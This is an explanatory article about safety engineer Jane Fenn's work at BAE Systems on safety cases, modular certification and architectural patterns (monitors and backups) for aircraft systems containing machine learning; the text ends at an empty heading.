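# Jane Fenn: safety cases and the assurance of aircraft systems at BAE Systems

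## Who is Jane Fenn, and what does her work involve?

Jane Fenn is a British safety engineer at BAE Systems, the UK aerospace and defence company. Her main subject is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. With colleagues from industry and the University of York, she has worked on how to write these arguments for aircraft software so that they need not be rewritten from scratch when the aircraft changes. Since 2023 she has also published on aircraft systems that contain machine learning, software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer.

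That second subject matters because an aircraft cannot enter service until an authority accepts that it is safe, and the usual ways of showing this were developed around conventional software. In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Wilkinson and colleagues (February 2023) set out how designers might arrange an aircraft system so that it stays safe even if its AI component cannot be fully trusted. They were members of the joint committee drafting AS6983, a standard for AI in aviation, for the standards bodies SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe. They worked on guidance about system architecture, the way a system's parts fit together. They thought that many people keen to build AI had little experience of safety engineering or certification, but that a formal standard was a poor place for teaching material, so they wrote the paper as a first attempt to help.

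### Career

Jane Fenn works in FalconWorks, the experimental aircraft part of BAE Systems' Air sector, according to a short biography from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a UK-based professional network for system safety. The biography is the best first-hand account of her career. She has worked in safety engineering as a practitioner, researcher and research manager, and is studying part-time for a PhD that involves safety cases. She is a Chartered Engineer and a Fellow of both the Institution of Engineering and Technology and the Safety and Reliability Society. No public source confirms that she also holds the title of engineering fellow or technical fellow at BAE Systems.

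Few dates are available for Fenn's career. In 2007 she was at BAE Systems' site in Brough, East Yorkshire, and was writing with colleagues about a trial by the Industrial Avionics Working Group. This consortium of aerospace companies developed a modular kind of safety case with Ministry of Defence funding. The me.sh profile *Jane Fenn*, which appears to be machine-written, also lists a degree and several earlier jobs, but no first-hand source confirms them.

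Fenn has helped explain the profession to newcomers. She was one of five authors of *How Do I Get Into Safety* (Hampton, Rivett and colleagues, 2022), a newsletter article on a question people often ask the Safety-Critical Systems Club. An earlier instalment, the club's *How Do I Get Into Safety?* (2021), gives one reason the question is awkward to answer, which is that safety engineers need a solid grounding in the underlying technology and in a particular industry before the safety work makes sense, so for many people it is a second career. In May 2023 the newsletter also ran *60 Secs with … Jane Fenn* (Fenn, 2023), a quick-fire interview about system safety and life.

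### Her part in the Safety-Critical Systems Club

The club dates from 1991. It holds a symposium in York every February, and its working groups write guidance that engineers in any industry can use. Fenn has been active in most of this work. She presented the 2023 paper at the symposium with Michael Wilkinson, also of BAE Systems. At the 2025 event she was a guest in a panel game in which delegates had to distinguish a person's true life story from two invented by an AI.

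The club named her as one of the 18 current members of its steering group in the February 2025 issue of its newsletter, *Safety Systems* (2025). According to *SCSC Steering Group*, the group has no written constitution, meets online, and gives advice that a separate operations team carries out.

Her more substantial post is chair of the Assurance Case Working Group. "Assurance" here means justified confidence that a system has a required property, such as safety, security or reliability. An assurance case is the same kind of document as a safety case, but it can cover any of these properties. Phil Williams still led the group in February 2025, and Fenn had taken over by the May issue of *Safety Systems* (2025), with Williams in support. The group's terms of reference, the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *ACWG ToR* (2021), commit it to guidance that is not tied to one industry and focus its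 work on topics where members see poor practice and little existing help. Its two main publications, version 3 of the standard for Goal Structuring Notation and the first edition of the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), came out before she became chair. She also co-chairs the club's Safe System Architecting Working Group with Siyuan Ji.

### What a safety case is for, and who reads it

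Suppose a company wants to put a new mission computer in a military jet. It can run tests, analyse the failures it can think of and review the code, but it still has to explain why the resulting reports, taken together, should persuade anyone that the jet is safe to fly. It does this in a safety case, which starts from a claim about the whole system, breaks the claim into smaller ones, and ties each of the smallest to a particular piece of evidence.

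In UK defence, the contractor usually writes the safety case, which has several readers. The customer, a project team in the Ministry of Defence, has to decide whether it can accept the remaining risk. The regulator for military flying is the Military Aviation Authority. An independent assessor looks for flaws in the argument and for evidence that does not support the claims based on it. The ministry also expects a project to have a safety committee. Its guidance, *SMP02. Safety Committee* (2024), describes a committee of people with safety responsibilities and others with relevant expertise, who oversee, review and endorse the safety work.

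This checking can fail. In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and broke up over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a competent safety case would have revealed the danger. He criticised BAE Systems, which had written the Nimrod's safety case; the ministry's project team, which had accepted it; and the defence technology company QinetiQ, which had acted as independent adviser. Fenn is not among the individuals he named. In Haddon-Cave's view, the people involved assumed that an aircraft that had flown for 30 years must be safe anyway, so the safety case became paperwork to support a conclusion they already held.

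Richard Hawkins of the University of York told the club's 2025 symposium that safety cases matter as much as ever but that practice is still often poor, as Paul Hampton reported in the May issue of the club's newsletter. Hawkins wanted engineers to use the techniques they have instead of adding more, and to write safety cases that look for ways in which the system may *not* be safe. Participants in a workshop at the same event also said that a safety case tends to stay as it was once a project has passed a major milestone, while the system it describes goes on changing.

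### How to read a GSN diagram

A long argument with many branches is hard to follow in ordinary prose. Readers lose track of which evidence supports which claim, and writers often do too. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s, presents the argument as a diagram instead. Each kind of statement has its own shape, and arrows show how the statements connect.

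A made-up example is enough to show how it works. Take a low-fuel warning light in a jet trainer.

| Element | Shape | What it contains here |
|---|---|---|
| Top goal | Rectangle | The low-fuel warning is acceptably safe in service |
| Context | Box with rounded ends | A two-seat trainer, flown in temperate and desert climates |
| Context | Box with rounded ends | The list of hazards from the hazard analysis |
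| Strategy | Parallelogram | Argue over each hazard in turn |
| First sub-goal | Rectangle | The warning is sufficiently unlikely to stay off when fuel is low |
| Second sub-goal | Rectangle | The warning is sufficiently unlikely to come on when fuel is ample |
| Evidence for the first sub-goal | Circle | Analysis of failures in the sensor, wiring and lamp |
| Evidence for the second sub-goal | Circle | Records of flight trials |

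The top goal is at the top of the page. Arrows with solid heads mean "is supported by" and run from the top goal to the strategy, from the strategy to each sub-goal, and from each sub-goal to its circle. Arrows with hollow heads mean "is to be understood in the context of" and run sideways to the context boxes. The reader can work down the page asking how the writer knows each claim, and back up checking whether the evidence is enough to support the claim above it.

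An argument drawn in this notation can still be unsound. The hazard list may be incomplete, and this one omits the possibility that the light might come on correctly but too late for the crew to reach an airfield. An assessor should spot that, and should also notice if every flight trial took place over Yorkshire in winter, because the context box also includes deserts. Such weaknesses are much easier to point out in the diagram than in the same argument spread over 200 pages of text.

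It also gives a first idea of how much work a change will take. If the company fits a different fuel sensor, it has to redo the failure analysis, and the trial records may no longer apply, but the strategy can probably stay the same. Tracing those effects is a large job for a real aircraft, which has thousands of connected claims, and much of Fenn's earlier work was about ways to limit that job.

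### Development assurance levels

The 2023 paper uses civil aviation's terms throughout for how much confidence a part needs. That depends first on the worst thing that could happen if a function fails. Nick Tudor explained the European rule for large aeroplanes in the May 2025 issue of *Safety Systems*. Under this rule, a catastrophic failure condition, such as one that would destroy the aircraft, must be "extremely improbable", which means an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less. It must also not result from any single failure. Less severe conditions have looser limits.

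The billion comes from some rough arithmetic in the guidance to the rule. Historically, large aeroplanes had about one serious accident per million flying hours, and around a tenth of those accidents came from failures in the aircraft's systems. That gives one in ten million for all systems together. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft might have about 100 separate catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally:

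10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each.

A probability works well for parts that wear out or break at random, but badly for design errors, because a software mistake produces the same wrong result in every aircraft of that type whenever the input that triggers it occurs. Engineers therefore add a second requirement, the development assurance level (DAL), which sets how rigorously a team must develop a function, or the hardware and software that carry it out. Level A is the most demanding and E the least.

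The table shows the usual figures for large aeroplanes next to those for drones in the highest-risk band that does not require full certification. Tudor reproduces the drone figures from recent European guidance.

| Worst effect of a failure | Large aeroplane: limit per flight hour | Large aeroplane: DAL | High-risk drone: limit per flight hour | High-risk drone: DAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A | 10⁻⁸ | B |
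| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B | 10⁻⁶ | C |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C | 10⁻⁴ | D |
| Minor | 10⁻³ | D | – | – |
| No effect on safety | none | E | – | – |

So the letter depends on the kind of aircraft as well as on the failure, and a drone with nobody aboard gets some relief.

Under DO-178C, the main civil standard for airborne software, a team has to meet 71 objectives at level A, 26 at level D and none at level E. Tests must exercise every statement in the program at level C, and at level A the team must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For a line such as "if the wheels are down *and* the speed is low", that requires tests in which only the wheels make the difference and tests in which only the speed does.

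Methods like these assume that someone wrote down what the software should do and then wrote code to do it. A trained neural network has no specific line of code for recognising a runway. Fenn and colleagues said in 2023 that aviation regulators had not accepted any approach for demonstrating high levels of assurance for machine learning, and that there was no accepted way to predict its failures per operating hour. An AI component in a critical role therefore had no accepted way to meet either part of the usual requirement, so they turned to the arrangement of the parts around it.

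## How can a safety case be changed without being rebuilt?

Standards in aerospace, rail and defence assume that a component built to a higher assurance level is less likely to fail dangerously. Weaver, Fenn and Kelly (2004) questioned that assumption in *A Pragmatic Approach to Reasoning about the Assurance of Safety Arguments*, long before Fenn wrote about AI. They proposed assessing how much confidence the safety argument justifies instead, and they tried the idea on an industrial case from aerospace.

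Graydon and Bate later made a related complaint in *The Nature and Content of Safety Contracts*. Standards usually let developers and assessors agree their own means of compliance, so you can't tell from a reused component's level what was done to achieve it.

If confidence rests on the argument, though, the argument has to stay correct as the aircraft changes, and keeping it correct was expensive.

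### The cost of a change

The companies in the Industrial Avionics Working Group (IAWG) examined what they were paying to recertify changed systems. Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues (2007) reported in *The Who, Where, How, Why and When of Modular and Incremental Certification* that, for all but the most trivial changes, the cost depended on the size and complexity of the whole system. Many changes cost about as much to certify as the original system had, or more. Companies therefore tended to save changes up and certify them in batches, so crews waited longer for each one.

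The parts of a safety argument depend on each other. Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat explain in *Facilitating the Maintenance of Safety Cases* that a change that looks minor can have large effects elsewhere in the argument. If the safety case is one undivided document, an engineer checking for those effects has no obvious place to stop.

New computer designs made this worse. In integrated modular avionics, several applications share computing hardware, and engineers can rearrange them during the aircraft's life. Kelly (2001), in *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, pointed out that the traditional safety case assumes a complete system in a fixed arrangement. A company would therefore need a new safety case for every arrangement it might use. Bate and Kelly, in *Architectural considerations in the certification of modular systems*, concluded that this would remove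 the flexibility that was the reason for buying such a computer.

IAWG wanted the cost of re-approving a changed system to depend on the size of the change. It called this goal incremental certification, which means redoing only the parts of the safety case that the change affects. To do this, engineers first need a modular safety case, which is divided into separate arguments with defined interfaces.

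### The Ministry of Defence trial

In 2006 the Ministry of Defence paid IAWG to try this on a real project. The group built a modular safety case for the mission computer software of an aircraft the ministry was buying from BAE Systems. Neither of the two papers on the trial names the aircraft. BAE Systems, AgustaWestland, General Dynamics UK, GE Aviation and Selex took part, Tim Kelly of the University of York advised, and QinetiQ acted as independent safety adviser.

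An ordinary safety case for the same software went ahead in parallel, so the aircraft's approval did not depend on the trial. The project would also have a full-size modular case to replace the ordinary one once the technique was mature enough. The trial covered only software and stopped at the modular safety case, because the procedure for handling a change was still under development.

### Choosing the boundaries

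The method starts with a forecast of how the system will change. In the trial, the team expected new requirements from the ministry, RAF air and ground crews, and regulators. It also expected changes in how the RAF used the aircraft, fixes for known and undiscovered faults, and replacements for hardware that manufacturers would stop making. The tools used to build the software would also become obsolete. These changes could combine in far too many ways to analyse, so the team shortened the list by considering each change's likelihood, size, frequency and complexity, and whether it affected safety.

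The team then draws the module boundaries so that each likely change affects as few modules as possible. Under principles taken from software design, a module should do one job, rely on few others and expose only what other modules need. A boundary that suits one expected change may be awkward for another, and the best division for the safety case may be a poor one for the software. IAWG advised assessing the safety case and software designs together and settling them over several rounds.

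### Dependencies and guarantees

The engineers write down what each part of the software guarantees and what it needs from elsewhere to keep that guarantee. IAWG called this record a dependency-guarantee relationship.

Jaradat and colleagues give an example from a fuel gauge system made by the truck manufacturer Scania. One piece of software guarantees that it will report whether fuel has fallen below 7% of the tank's capacity. It can do this only if four conditions hold, one of which is that it receives a figure for the total fuel. A second piece of software guarantees that figure if its own three conditions hold.

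The example from Fenn and colleagues has the same structure with letters in place of fuel. Element A provides guarantee G1 if dependency D1 holds. Element B provides G2 if both D2 and D3 hold. G1 happens to be just what D2 requires, so the engineers can join the two:

D1 → G1

G1 → D2

D2 and D3 → G2

therefore D1 and D3 → G2.

A now satisfies D2, so only D1 and D3 remain. Other parts of the system have to satisfy those in turn, which continues the chain.

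The benefit is that engineers know where to look when something changes. Suppose a supplier delivers a new version of A that still provides G1 but also needs a further condition, D4. Someone must now find support for D4, but the reasoning inside B still holds. If the new version instead provides only something weaker than G1, D2 loses its support, and the engineers have to re-examine B and perhaps everything that relies on G2.

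All this relies on having found every dependency. The trial team searched for them by hand and judged that good enough for the level of assurance this software needed, but thought higher-risk systems would need a more formal method.

The engineers next write an argument for each module, showing that it meets its guarantees. Many of these arguments make no claim about safety, since software that passes on a fuel figure is not dangerous in itself. The safety argument appears only when the modules are combined. This suits suppliers, who often have to write a "safety case" for a component without knowing much about the hazards in the finished aircraft. A supplier can instead argue for what its component does, list what the component needs, and leave the hazards to the company that assembles the aircraft.

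### Joining the modules

The links between modules caused most of the practical trouble. In *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts*, Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues (2007) describe what went wrong when they used the existing tools.

GSN already had a symbol called an away goal, which refers to a specific claim in another module. Away goals are easy to read, but they tie modules together. If module A refers to a claim in module B and the argument in B changes, someone has to edit A so that it refers to the right claim again. Modules were meant to limit that kind of knock-on work.

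Looser links also had problems. A writer could mark the claim as undeveloped, but that mark is also used for unfinished arguments, so a reader could not tell which was meant. Naming the supporting module without naming a claim in it was clearer, but the writer then had to decide at the start where the support would come from.

Kelly had suggested recording each link in a table, called a safety case contract, that listed which claim in one module supported which claim in another. The IAWG team found the tables hard to fill in. The tables had no place for the sometimes complicated reasoning that connected the two claims, and they were separate from the diagram, so someone reading the argument could not see that a link existed.

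The team kept the contract and drew it in GSN as a small, separate module. The team's example concerns applications that share a computer. The applications module contains the claim that the computing architecture prevents undesired communications between applications. Whoever writes that module needs the claim to be true but doesn't need to know how the architecture achieves it. The architecture module contains a claim about partitioning, which keeps the applications apart.

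The applications module points only to the contract. In the contract, the claim that needs support is at the top and the partitioning claim is below it. Between them the writer can put a strategy and a justification of why partitioning is enough. If the architecture changes and a different claim has to provide the support, the engineers rewrite the contract and leave the applications module unchanged.

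The contract also has to include the context of both claims. In the example, a note low down in the architecture module limits the evidence to two partitions, p and q, but someone who read only the headline claim would assume that it covered every partition. The contract's author therefore has to check the context above the claim that needs support and any restrictions below the claim that provides it.

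Each module's owner decides which of its claims other modules may use. Allowing them to use fewer claims makes the effects of a change easier to trace but the module harder to reuse.

The team hoped that a later definition of GSN would include its proposals, and contracts between modules did become part of the notation. Graydon and Bate cite the first version of the community standard, from 2011, for these contracts. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group put off further development of the modular notation in its *GSN Community Standard Version 2* (2018) because it did not think the notation was mature enough. The group took up that work in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), whose definition of the notation includes a section on inter-module contracts. Contributors to Version 3 include Fenn, Hawkins, Kelly, Yvonne Oakshott and Phil Williams, who all co-wrote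 the 2007 certification paper.

### The problem of context

Kelly's original contracts required the modules' contexts to be consistent. In the trial this proved extremely difficult, because separate teams working on different kinds of software use different terms. The architecture module may refer to operating system modes that the applications team does not know about. The two contexts then fail to match, even though partitioning may still provide everything the applications need.

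Fenn and colleagues suggested a more practical test. The supporting claim must satisfy the claim it supports in the circumstances which that second claim assumes, and the contexts of both claims must be able to hold at once. If one module assumes that a backup processor is always running and the other assumes that it is switched off to save power, the combined argument is unsound, however good each half is. The team had no general way to check this and said that the problem needed more work.

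It was still unresolved six years later, when Fenn (2013) called context the heart of the challenge in *Transferable Safety*, a set of slides for which she is the only named author. By then she was working on a more ambitious problem. IAWG's modules described the gap a component would leave if it were removed from an aircraft, so that engineers could judge what might replace it. BAE Systems now wanted to describe the component itself well enough to use it in quite different aircraft, and to reuse the evidence that came with radios and navigation equipment built to civil standards.

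A checklist can catch simple mismatches, such as two teams using different units of measurement. Fenn was more concerned about facts that the original designers never wrote down because they seemed too obvious on their project. She also wondered whether too much context might be as bad as too little. She gave the example of a variant aircraft that needs exactly the same behaviour from its software but has a different compiler or a faster processor. It is then unclear which of the old test results still count.

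Differences between regulators add to the difficulty. Under the UK military standard of the time, engineers deciding how much assurance a component needed could consider anything that made a hazard less likely to lead to an accident. The civil rules allowed a reduction in assurance only for independent systems, so a supplier would find it very hard to write one process that satisfied both. Fenn proposed what she called short-term workarounds: a standard template for safety information, a declaration by the developer of the available assurance evidence, and a checklist of context that people can anticipate.

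### When the method pays

Modular safety cases take more analysis at the start, so a company needs some reason to expect the money back. Fenn and colleagues gave five criteria:

| Criterion | What the company should ask |
|---|---|
| Expected changes | Would the module boundaries contain them better than a single safety case would? |
| Reuse | Will the same parts appear elsewhere, in a compatible setting? |
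| Modular design | Can engineers argue about each part separately, and show that the parts do not interfere with one another? |
| Bought-in components | Will the vendors supply an argument, or at least enough evidence? |
| Size and complexity | Is the system large enough for the savings to exceed the extra work? |

A small system may fail on the last point alone, because re-approving all of it costs too little to be worth avoiding. For a large system, a change may be unaffordable unless the company can isolate it. IAWG tried this assessment on a helicopter project, and added that a suitable system also needs a supportive customer, adequate software tools and trained people.

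### What the evidence supports

The trial showed that engineers could write a modular safety case for the software of a real mission computer, but not that this made changes cheaper. The authors expected lower costs, but neither paper reports a measured saving. A conventional safety case existed for the same software, but the papers do not compare the effort each required. Putting the same change through both would have been a more important test, but the trial ended before that stage.

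The team had also derived the dependencies and guarantees from an existing design. It believed the benefits would be greater if engineers planned the safety case early enough to influence the design. That is plausible, but this trial could not test it. The shortage of evidence extends well beyond IAWG, and the review *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* discusses what research could show whether safety case methods work and are worth the effort.

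IAWG refined the method through further trials and in 2012 published a fuller process, which included steps for assessing a change and rebuilding the affected modules. Jaradat and colleagues thought the guidance still gave too little detail on the most important step, working out what a change affects. Its worked example gave only the results.

They proposed labelling each piece of evidence with its version and the versions of everything that went into it. In their truck example, engineers merge the fuel estimation and low-fuel warning software to make room for a new feature that calculates the remaining range. The researchers used the labels to find out-of-date tests and suspect claims, and their analysis listed six affected items across three modules. They did these checks by hand on an imagined change, so their study doesn't show a saving either.

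Another objection is that a safety case may not divide along the same lines as the system's architecture, an observation that Rushby credits to Ibrahim Habli and Tim Kelly in *Certification Opportunities for IMA*. In Graydon and Bate's example, engineers might analyse a car's speed control and stability control separately, find nothing wrong with either, and miss what the two do together on a slippery road. IAWG's 2012 process partly addresses this by including extra modules for the combined behaviour of connected parts, but someone still has to think of the combination.

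Graydon and Bate studied contracts that state what a software component guarantees under given assumptions, the same form as IAWG's dependencies and guarantees. Their main criticism is that nobody can be sure the list of assumptions is complete. People cannot reliably list everything their software relies on, and a formal model may leave out something important about the real world. The more formal search that IAWG recommended for high-risk systems might therefore find more dependencies, but it could not prove that none were missing.

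The Ariane 5 rocket is the standard example. Its guidance software included code from Ariane 4. On Ariane 5's first flight, in 1996, the code failed to fit a 64-bit number into a 16-bit space, and the rocket was lost about forty seconds after take-off. The developers had assumed that code which worked well on Ariane 4 would suit Ariane 5.

Graydon and Bate would therefore let developers reuse a component's safety argument only after a safety analysis of the new system. The component's guarantees must meet the requirements that this analysis produces, its stated assumptions must hold, and the analysts must find nothing in the new setting that undermines the old evidence. Some evidence has to be redone regardless. For instance, engineers who recompile the software for a different processor must rerun its tests even if the code is identical.

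This criticism applies most strongly to moving components between aircraft, the problem Fenn described in 2013. When an aircraft keeps most of its design and changes one part, most of the unwritten assumptions probably still hold, and Graydon and Bate left that situation for later work. But a faster processor in the same aircraft can break an unrecorded assumption about timing. A modular safety case can save engineers from rewriting arguments that still hold, but they have to look beyond the listed dependencies to identify those arguments.

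## Can established aircraft designs make an AI component safe?

Aircraft designers already use parts they can't fully trust, such as off-the-shelf software, by arranging the system so that a failure in one part does no serious harm. In their 2023 paper, Fenn and colleagues asked whether the same arrangements would work when the untrusted part is AI. They concluded that these arrangements remain valid in principle, but that designers will have to modify them because machine learning fails in its own ways.

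Fenn and Wilkinson wrote the paper with Mark Nicholson of the University of York and Ganesh Pai, who worked for the contractor KBR at NASA's Ames Research Center. They concentrated on neural networks and assumed that a project had already decided to use one. For each arrangement, they worked out from basic principles what could go wrong and considered what level of assurance each part would then need. They ran no experiments. Readers can check the reasoning, but they can't use it to determine how often a particular design would fail.

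### Five ways to fail

Before engineers can choose an arrangement, they need a list of the ways each part could go wrong. The paper reports limited guidance on this for software and points to SHARD, a method from a 1999 doctoral thesis at York, in which an analyst applies a set of guidewords to the information that passes between parts.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives the example of a system that alerts the crew to "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis. It detects the signs with a camera and a neural network. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, the pilot takes three seconds to react, and the brakes slow the aircraft by 6 metres per second every second. At 30 knots, it travels about 46 metres before braking starts and another 20 before it stops, so a useful alert has to come at least 66 metres before the sign.

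| Guideword | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The information never arrives | The aircraft nears a sign and there is no alert |
| Commission | It arrives when nothing requires it | An alert sounds on an open taxiway |
| Early | It arrives sooner than intended | An alert sounds for a sign beyond the crew's next turning |
| Late | It arrives later than intended | An alert sounds 40 metres from the sign |
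| Value | Its content is wrong | The alert names the wrong taxiway (if it gives a name at all) |

Fenn and colleagues thought that AI might need further guidewords, but they left that for later work.

Pai corrected an earlier safety assessment of this system, which had treated a missing alert as a loss of the alerting function. An alert can also be missing because the network failed to recognise the sign, even though all the equipment is running normally. Engineers call this erroneous function. It is usually harder to detect than a loss of function, where the output stops, and it causes most of the difficulty with AI.

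### One channel with no protection

ARP 4754, the aerospace industry's 1996 guidance on developing aircraft systems, lists five architectural patterns (reusable arrangements of parts). The 2023 paper covers two of them, a monitor and a backup, along with the simplest possible design and some combinations.

One invented example can illustrate all of these. A neural network finds the runway in camera images and passes the runway's position to the autopilot. The developers trained it on images taken in good visibility. The aircraft descends into fog, and the network reports the runway 50 metres to the left of its true position. Suppose that following such an error could destroy the aircraft, so the function as a whole needs development assurance level (DAL) A, the most rigorous.

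In a single channel design, the network's output goes straight to the autopilot, so a wrong output turns the aircraft towards the wrong place. The network must also meet every safety requirement on the function, including level A and the limit on how often it may fail. Aviation had no accepted way to predict a network's failure rate. The authors noted one claim to have done so, in a 2020 report from the European regulator and the company Daedalean, but said important details of the method were not public. They thought a single channel might be acceptable where the safety requirements were minimal, but probably not where they were moderate or higher.

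Pai's sign detector is at the undemanding end. It only assists a pilot who is also looking out for signs, so the safety assessment rated its failure as minor. The network and its associated processing may miss a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. The system examines 12 images and confirms a sign if it appears in at least six, so it misses the sign only when the network fails on seven or more. If the network fails on each image with probability 0.1, independently of the others, the chance of that is

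Σ (12 choose k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹²⁻ᵏ, for k from 7 to 12, ≈ 0.00005,

which is well inside the limit of 0.0002. A network that is wrong on one image in ten could therefore be good enough.

Fog undermines this calculation, because fog that hides the sign in one image will probably hide it in the next eleven. Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent, and offers the method only for setting a target. Showing that a network meets the target requires tests on realistic sequences of images. The runway example would be far harder, since the hourly limit for a catastrophic failure is a million times stricter than for a minor failure.

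### Adding a monitor

In active-monitor parallel design, a simpler second part, the monitor, checks the part that contains the AI, which the paper calls the "complex function". If the check fails, the monitor disconnects the output or marks it as invalid, which protects against erroneous function. The team develops the monitor to level A and can develop the complex function to level C. This works well with conventional software because the most rigorous work is on something small.

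The drop to level C is especially useful for AI. Engineers will not be able to use the first issue of the draft standard for machine learning in aviation above level C, and it covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, according to SAE International & EUROCAE's presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that researchers have shown machine learning can fit conventional assurance methods up to level C in a few applications, including recognising runway signs. Formal acceptance is taking longer. The committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), which came out that month, still lists it as under development. In September the European regulator had not yet responded to comments on its first proposed AI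 rules, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

Even if a network can reach level C, someone has to build the level A monitor. A conventional monitor often does little more than check that numbers are within a sensible range. In the example, the foggy image has ordinary brightness values, and 50 metres to the left is a possible place for a runway, so both would pass. Designers can add more checks, but each one makes the monitor more complicated and harder to verify, and the arrangement depends on the monitor being simple.

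If the monitor does catch the error, it disconnects the network and leaves the aircraft without guidance at low altitude in fog. The pattern makes sense only if losing the function is less dangerous than acting on a wrong output, which may not be true during a landing.

### Adding a backup

A backup parallel design deals with that loss. The complex function runs until it fails, then suspends itself and alerts a backup to take over. Under the existing guidance, the complex function can be at level A and the backup at level C, provided the two are sufficiently independent. Fenn and colleagues suggested reversing this for AI, with the network at level C and a backup built with conventional technology at level A.

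The handover is the weak point because only the complex function can start it. A highly assured backup therefore depends on the least trusted part of the system to report its own errors. In the fog, the network keeps producing runway positions as usual, so the backup never takes over. Developers normally surround a network with conventional software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs, but the authors knew of little evidence that this software could diagnose such errors.

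The designers also have to decide how capable the backup should be. It could do the same job as the network or offer a reduced "limp home" service, which here might mean climbing away and diverting to another airport. The reduced service may be fine if fog is rare. At an airport with fog most mornings, the aircraft would often rely on the backup, and the safety argument would have to cover those flights too.

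### Putting the two together

Engineers found long ago that neither pattern was practical alone, and they now usually combine the two. A monitor checks the complex function and switches to a conventional backup when something is wrong, so the network no longer has to detect its own faults. For conventional software that must meet level A overall, the monitor and the backup are both at level A and the complex function is at level C.

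The authors did not think this allocation would carry over easily to AI. The monitor needs a rule for when to switch, and engineers must base that rule on where the network performs badly. They learn much of this from developing and testing the network, which they do with only level C rigour. Suppose testers conclude that the network is reliable down to 800 metres of visibility, when the true figure is 1,200. Even a flawless level A monitor would switch at 800 metres, after the network had already become unreliable.

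Switching to the backup can also be a hazard. If the backup estimates the runway's position differently, or takes longer to do so, switching just before touchdown might be worse than not switching. Designers currently assume that a monitor is much cheaper to develop and assure than the function it watches, but the authors doubted that this would hold for AI.

They considered several places to put the monitor, each of which requires the designers to know something different:

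| What the monitor watches | How it might catch the fog | What the designers need to know |
|---|---|---|
| The network's inputs | The camera image has too little contrast | How the network's outputs depend on its inputs, at least well enough to say which images it cannot handle |
| The network's outputs | The reported runway position jumps suddenly | What counts as a safe output, without seeing the image behind it |
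| The environment, through a separate sensor | A visibility sensor gives a reading below the limit | Every condition that makes the network perform badly |

Monitoring the outputs also creates a timing problem. The network may run on specialised hardware and produce results faster than the monitor is designed for, so the monitor could compare a new output with an outdated expected value. A monitor that checks both inputs and outputs is the general form of runtime assurance, one of the newer designs proposed for AI.

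The separate sensor suits the fog example best, because fog is an obvious problem for a camera and instruments can measure it. But the sensor only covers conditions that someone has thought of. If low sun on a wet runway causes the network to make errors, the visibility sensor won't detect the problem, because visibility is good.

### Can a monitor see well enough?

The 2023 paper cites an objection to the separate sensor from researchers at SRI International, a research institute in California. In *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (2020), Jha, Rushby and Shankar wrote mainly about self-driving cars, but their argument also applies to the landing example. To check the network's answer, a monitor has to find the runway independently. If it uses conventional software, it will probably be less accurate than the network and raise false alarms. If conventional software is accurate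 enough, the aircraft could have used it instead of the network. If the monitor uses its own neural network, that network also has to be assured, and it will probably be worse than the first because a company will spend less on developing it.

A monitor with a poorer view can also do harm. Jha and colleagues imagine a car that moves over to give a cyclist more room, while a separate lane-keeping function steers it back towards the cyclist.

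However, in an exception the 2023 paper leaves out, they endorse independent monitors for last-second protection, such as automatic emergency braking, and for checking that a system is operating in the conditions it was designed for. The visibility sensor does the second job. It doesn't need to find the runway, so it doesn't matter that the network is better at finding it. The objection therefore has little force against the design Fenn and colleagues were discussing, though it is much stronger against a monitor that has to judge whether the network's output is correct.

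For that harder job, Jha and colleagues propose model-centred assurance. The system keeps a model of its surroundings and uses it to predict what the sensors will report next. If the prediction is nearly right, the system corrects the model slightly. A large error counts as a "surprise", and a second level of software works out whether the cause is a sensor, the model or a real change in the world. When fog hides the lane markings from a car's cameras, for instance, that software might work out where the lanes are from the movements of nearby cars on radar. The monitor then checks planned actions against the same model, or against another built from much the same sensors, so it no longer relies on inferior information about the surroundings.

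In the landing example, the system would predict the runway's next position from its previous position and the aircraft's movement. A sudden jump of 50 metres would be a surprise. But if the network had placed the runway 50 metres to the left from the first image, each prediction would agree with the next wrong report. Jha and colleagues recognise this weakness. A car that can't detect red cars will also predict none, so it will find no discrepancy before it hits one. Jha and colleagues would look for such faults before the system enters service, using a few million miles of simulated driving.

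The 2020 paper was purely conceptual. By 2022, Jha, Rushby and Shankar had some results, but their slides from that year, also called *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems*, still listed experimental validation as a need. Fenn and colleagues did not assess the idea for aviation, because it did not match any of the patterns they were studying.

Researchers are still working on the monitor problem. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) starts from the premise that monitoring methods from separate research communities each cover only some of the risks. It sorts the methods by the risks they address and applies the scheme to landing by camera. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) call the limited performance of monitors a major bottleneck. They propose letting a monitor use the outputs of the machine learning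 it checks, which designers normally forbid, and derive conditions under which the system would still be safe.

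## Do designs proposed for AI meet aviation's safety rules?

Besides the established arrangements, Fenn and colleagues examined four newer patterns that other researchers had proposed for AI or for untrusted software in general. They concluded that none would be easy to adopt in aviation and that some, in their current form, might be unsuitable for the most critical functions. Regulators have since moved towards accepting machine learning in less critical roles, but are keeping it out of the most critical ones for now.

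### Runtime assurance

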